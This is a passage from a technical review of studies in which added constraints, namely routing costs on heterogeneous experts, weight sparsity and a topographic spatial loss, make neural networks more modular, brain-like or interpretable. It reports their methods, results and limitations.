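Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, penalized the use of large components instead of long connections, which is closer to the brain's energy constraint than to its wiring cost. Their models have three layers, each with a recurrent expert of 32 neurons, another of 16, and a skip connection that passes the input on unchanged. A router weights these three components at every step. The models learned 82 cognitive tasks of varying difficulty.

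The complexity of the pathway that a model uses for a task is

complexity = average over time of Σ_j w_j s_j²

where s_j is the number of neurons in expert j, and skip connections count as zero. A layer that gives 50% of the weight to the skip connection, 30% to the small expert and 20% to the large one has a complexity of 0.3 × 256 + 0.2 × 1,024 ≈ 282.

Cook and colleagues added this quantity to the training loss. In another version, they divided it by the model's current error on the task. If the error falls from 2 to 0.1, the penalty for the same pathway becomes 20 times as large, so a model can use large experts while it is learning a task and move to smaller ones later. They trained 20 models of each kind and compared the complexity of the pathways across tasks.

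| Training | Average correlation between models |
|---|---|
| No routing cost | 0.03 |
| Routing cost | 0.15 |
| Routing cost divided by error | 0.71 |
| The same, with expert dropout | 0.51 |

They conclude that pathways don't form without a cost. The correlation of 0.03 doesn't quite show this, because it is measured between different models. Without a cost, one model might always use the large expert for a task and another might always use the small one, so each would have a clear pathway but the correlation between them would be low. The cost pushes every model toward saving the large experts for hard tasks. *Brain-Like Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (2025), a shorter conference paper, reports a correlation between a task's difficulty and its pathway's complexity of 0.12 without the cost and 0.62 with the scaled cost.

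Removing experts provides better evidence. Expert dropout randomly switches off low-weight experts during training. In models trained without it, blocking every expert with a weight below 2.5% lowered accuracy from about 98% to about 16%, so even experts that the router hardly used were essential. Models trained with expert dropout lost only about 10 points in the same test, but they started from about 86%. Pathways that work on their own therefore required expert dropout as a second constraint, which made the models noticeably less accurate.

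In the final models, removing the largest expert from each layer impaired hard tasks much more than easy ones. In models trained without the constraints, the same removal reduced performance on all tasks almost to chance. The final models therefore divide tasks by difficulty, but this doesn't show that different kinds of tasks use different experts. The designers also built the experts into the architecture, as in Switch Transformer, where Zhang, Zeng and colleagues found functional experts even though the experts are all the same size.

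### Transformers with most weights set to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small GPT-2-style transformers on Python code with a limit on connections. After each update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained. They also limited activity, though less severely, by allowing about a quarter of activations to be nonzero. The limit on connections applied to their number, not their length, as in one of Clune and colleagues' experiments.

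For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that kept the model's error at a target level, with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In a sparse model, this took two neurons and one attention head:

1. One neuron detects that a token is a quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double.
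2. At the end of the text, the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the output.

The full circuit has 9 connections. On average, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing the circuits severely impaired performance on the tasks, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

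Part of this difference comes from how the researchers counted connections. They removed whole nodes, such as neurons and coordinates of the stream, and then counted every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes. Suppose a circuit contains 10 neurons and the 10 coordinates they read from. In a dense model, this circuit has 100 connections, including any that hardly matter. In a sparse model where each neuron reads two coordinates, it has 20, so it is counted as five times smaller even though it has the same number of nodes. Gao and colleagues say that removing individual connections would be better, but they removed nodes because it takes less computation.

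A small circuit isn't necessarily separate from the rest of the network. The four components in the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to it. The circuit uses 9 of these, and the other 32 may serve different tasks. Some of the components have the same meaning throughout the training data. But in circuits for more complex tasks, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though less than in dense models.

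*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined individual weights in one of these models and in other sparse and dense transformers. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained one at a time, a far larger fraction than in the dense models.

For a fixed total number of parameters, sparser models had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made its circuits smaller and its predictions better, but Gao and colleagues couldn't yet keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense ones, both to train and to run.

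Dense models may use some of the same mechanisms in a less compact form. One sparse model computed a list's nesting depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text, so the researchers predicted that it would make errors on very long lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. In another experiment, the researchers trained a sparse model together with linear maps that translated its activity into that of a dense model. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the dense model more likely to output the other type. Both results come from very simple tasks, but they suggest that the limit on connections may partly reorganize computations that dense models perform anyway.

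### A transformer arranged on a sheet

A topographic model gives every unit a position and trains neighbouring units to respond alike, as they do in the brain's cortex. *Topoformer* (2025) applied this idea to transformer language models. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, extended it to a model that processes images, sound and text. They started with Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and arranged the outputs of all its layers on one two-dimensional sheet. They then fine-tuned it on 4,364 videos with an additional loss:

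spatial loss = ½ (1 − corr(r_ij, d_ij))

Here r_ij is the correlation between the responses of units i and j, and d_ij is 1 / (1 + the distance between them). The loss is low when the units with the most similar responses are also the closest together. The researchers treat the loss as a stand-in for wiring cost, but it doesn't measure or penalize any connections.

The control was the same model, fine-tuned on the same videos without the spatial loss. Localizers for faces, scenes, voices, language and other categories found selective units in both versions, in similar numbers and with similar strength. These units were scattered over the sheet in the control but formed large clusters in the topographic version, called Topo-Omni. Clustering improved much less for language, reasoning and social understanding than for vision and hearing. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues attribute this to testing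 these abilities with text when the sheet had been trained on video and sound.

The clusters cost nothing measurable in performance. Topo-Omni answered 43.8% of questions correctly on a test that combines images, sound and text, compared with 43.7% for the control. The design helps to explain why. After each layer, a learned matrix W converts the output x into activity on the sheet, and its pseudo-inverse converts it back. If W is invertible,

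W⁻¹(Wx) = x

so the detour doesn't change what the next layer receives. The sheet can therefore put similar units next to each other without changing what the model computes.

The researchers also suppressed the most face-selective 10% of units in the part of Topo-Omni that processes images. The model almost entirely stopped recognizing faces but still recognized most bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units for those other categories hardly affected face recognition. However, the researchers pushed the face-selective units away from their typical response to faces, which is harsher than removing their contribution. Because the control had equally selective units, the result also doesn't show that grouping units made the effect more selective.

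### What the constraints add

*Growing Brains* penalized connections in small networks, while Topo-Omni rewarded similarity between neighbours in a transformer. In both studies, the constraint brought parts with similar functions together in space, but functional specialization also appeared without the constraint.

The evidence for smaller circuits comes from transformers, but only from small ones that perform simple coding tasks.

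The evidence for fewer connections between groups comes from small networks, such as those Clune and colleagues evolved with a connection cost. Gao and colleagues reduced the number of connections everywhere, which doesn't necessarily produce modules. For example, if each neuron kept a few connections to random neurons, the network would be very sparse but have no modules.

Separability depends most on this last property, and Béna and Goodman's results suggest that moderately reducing the connections between groups would not be enough to achieve it. To test this directly in transformers, researchers could take a sparse and a dense model with the same prediction error, remove the circuit for one task from each, and measure how much performance drops on all the other tasks. If it dropped less in the sparse model, limiting connections would have made the model's functions more separable as well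 as its circuits smaller.
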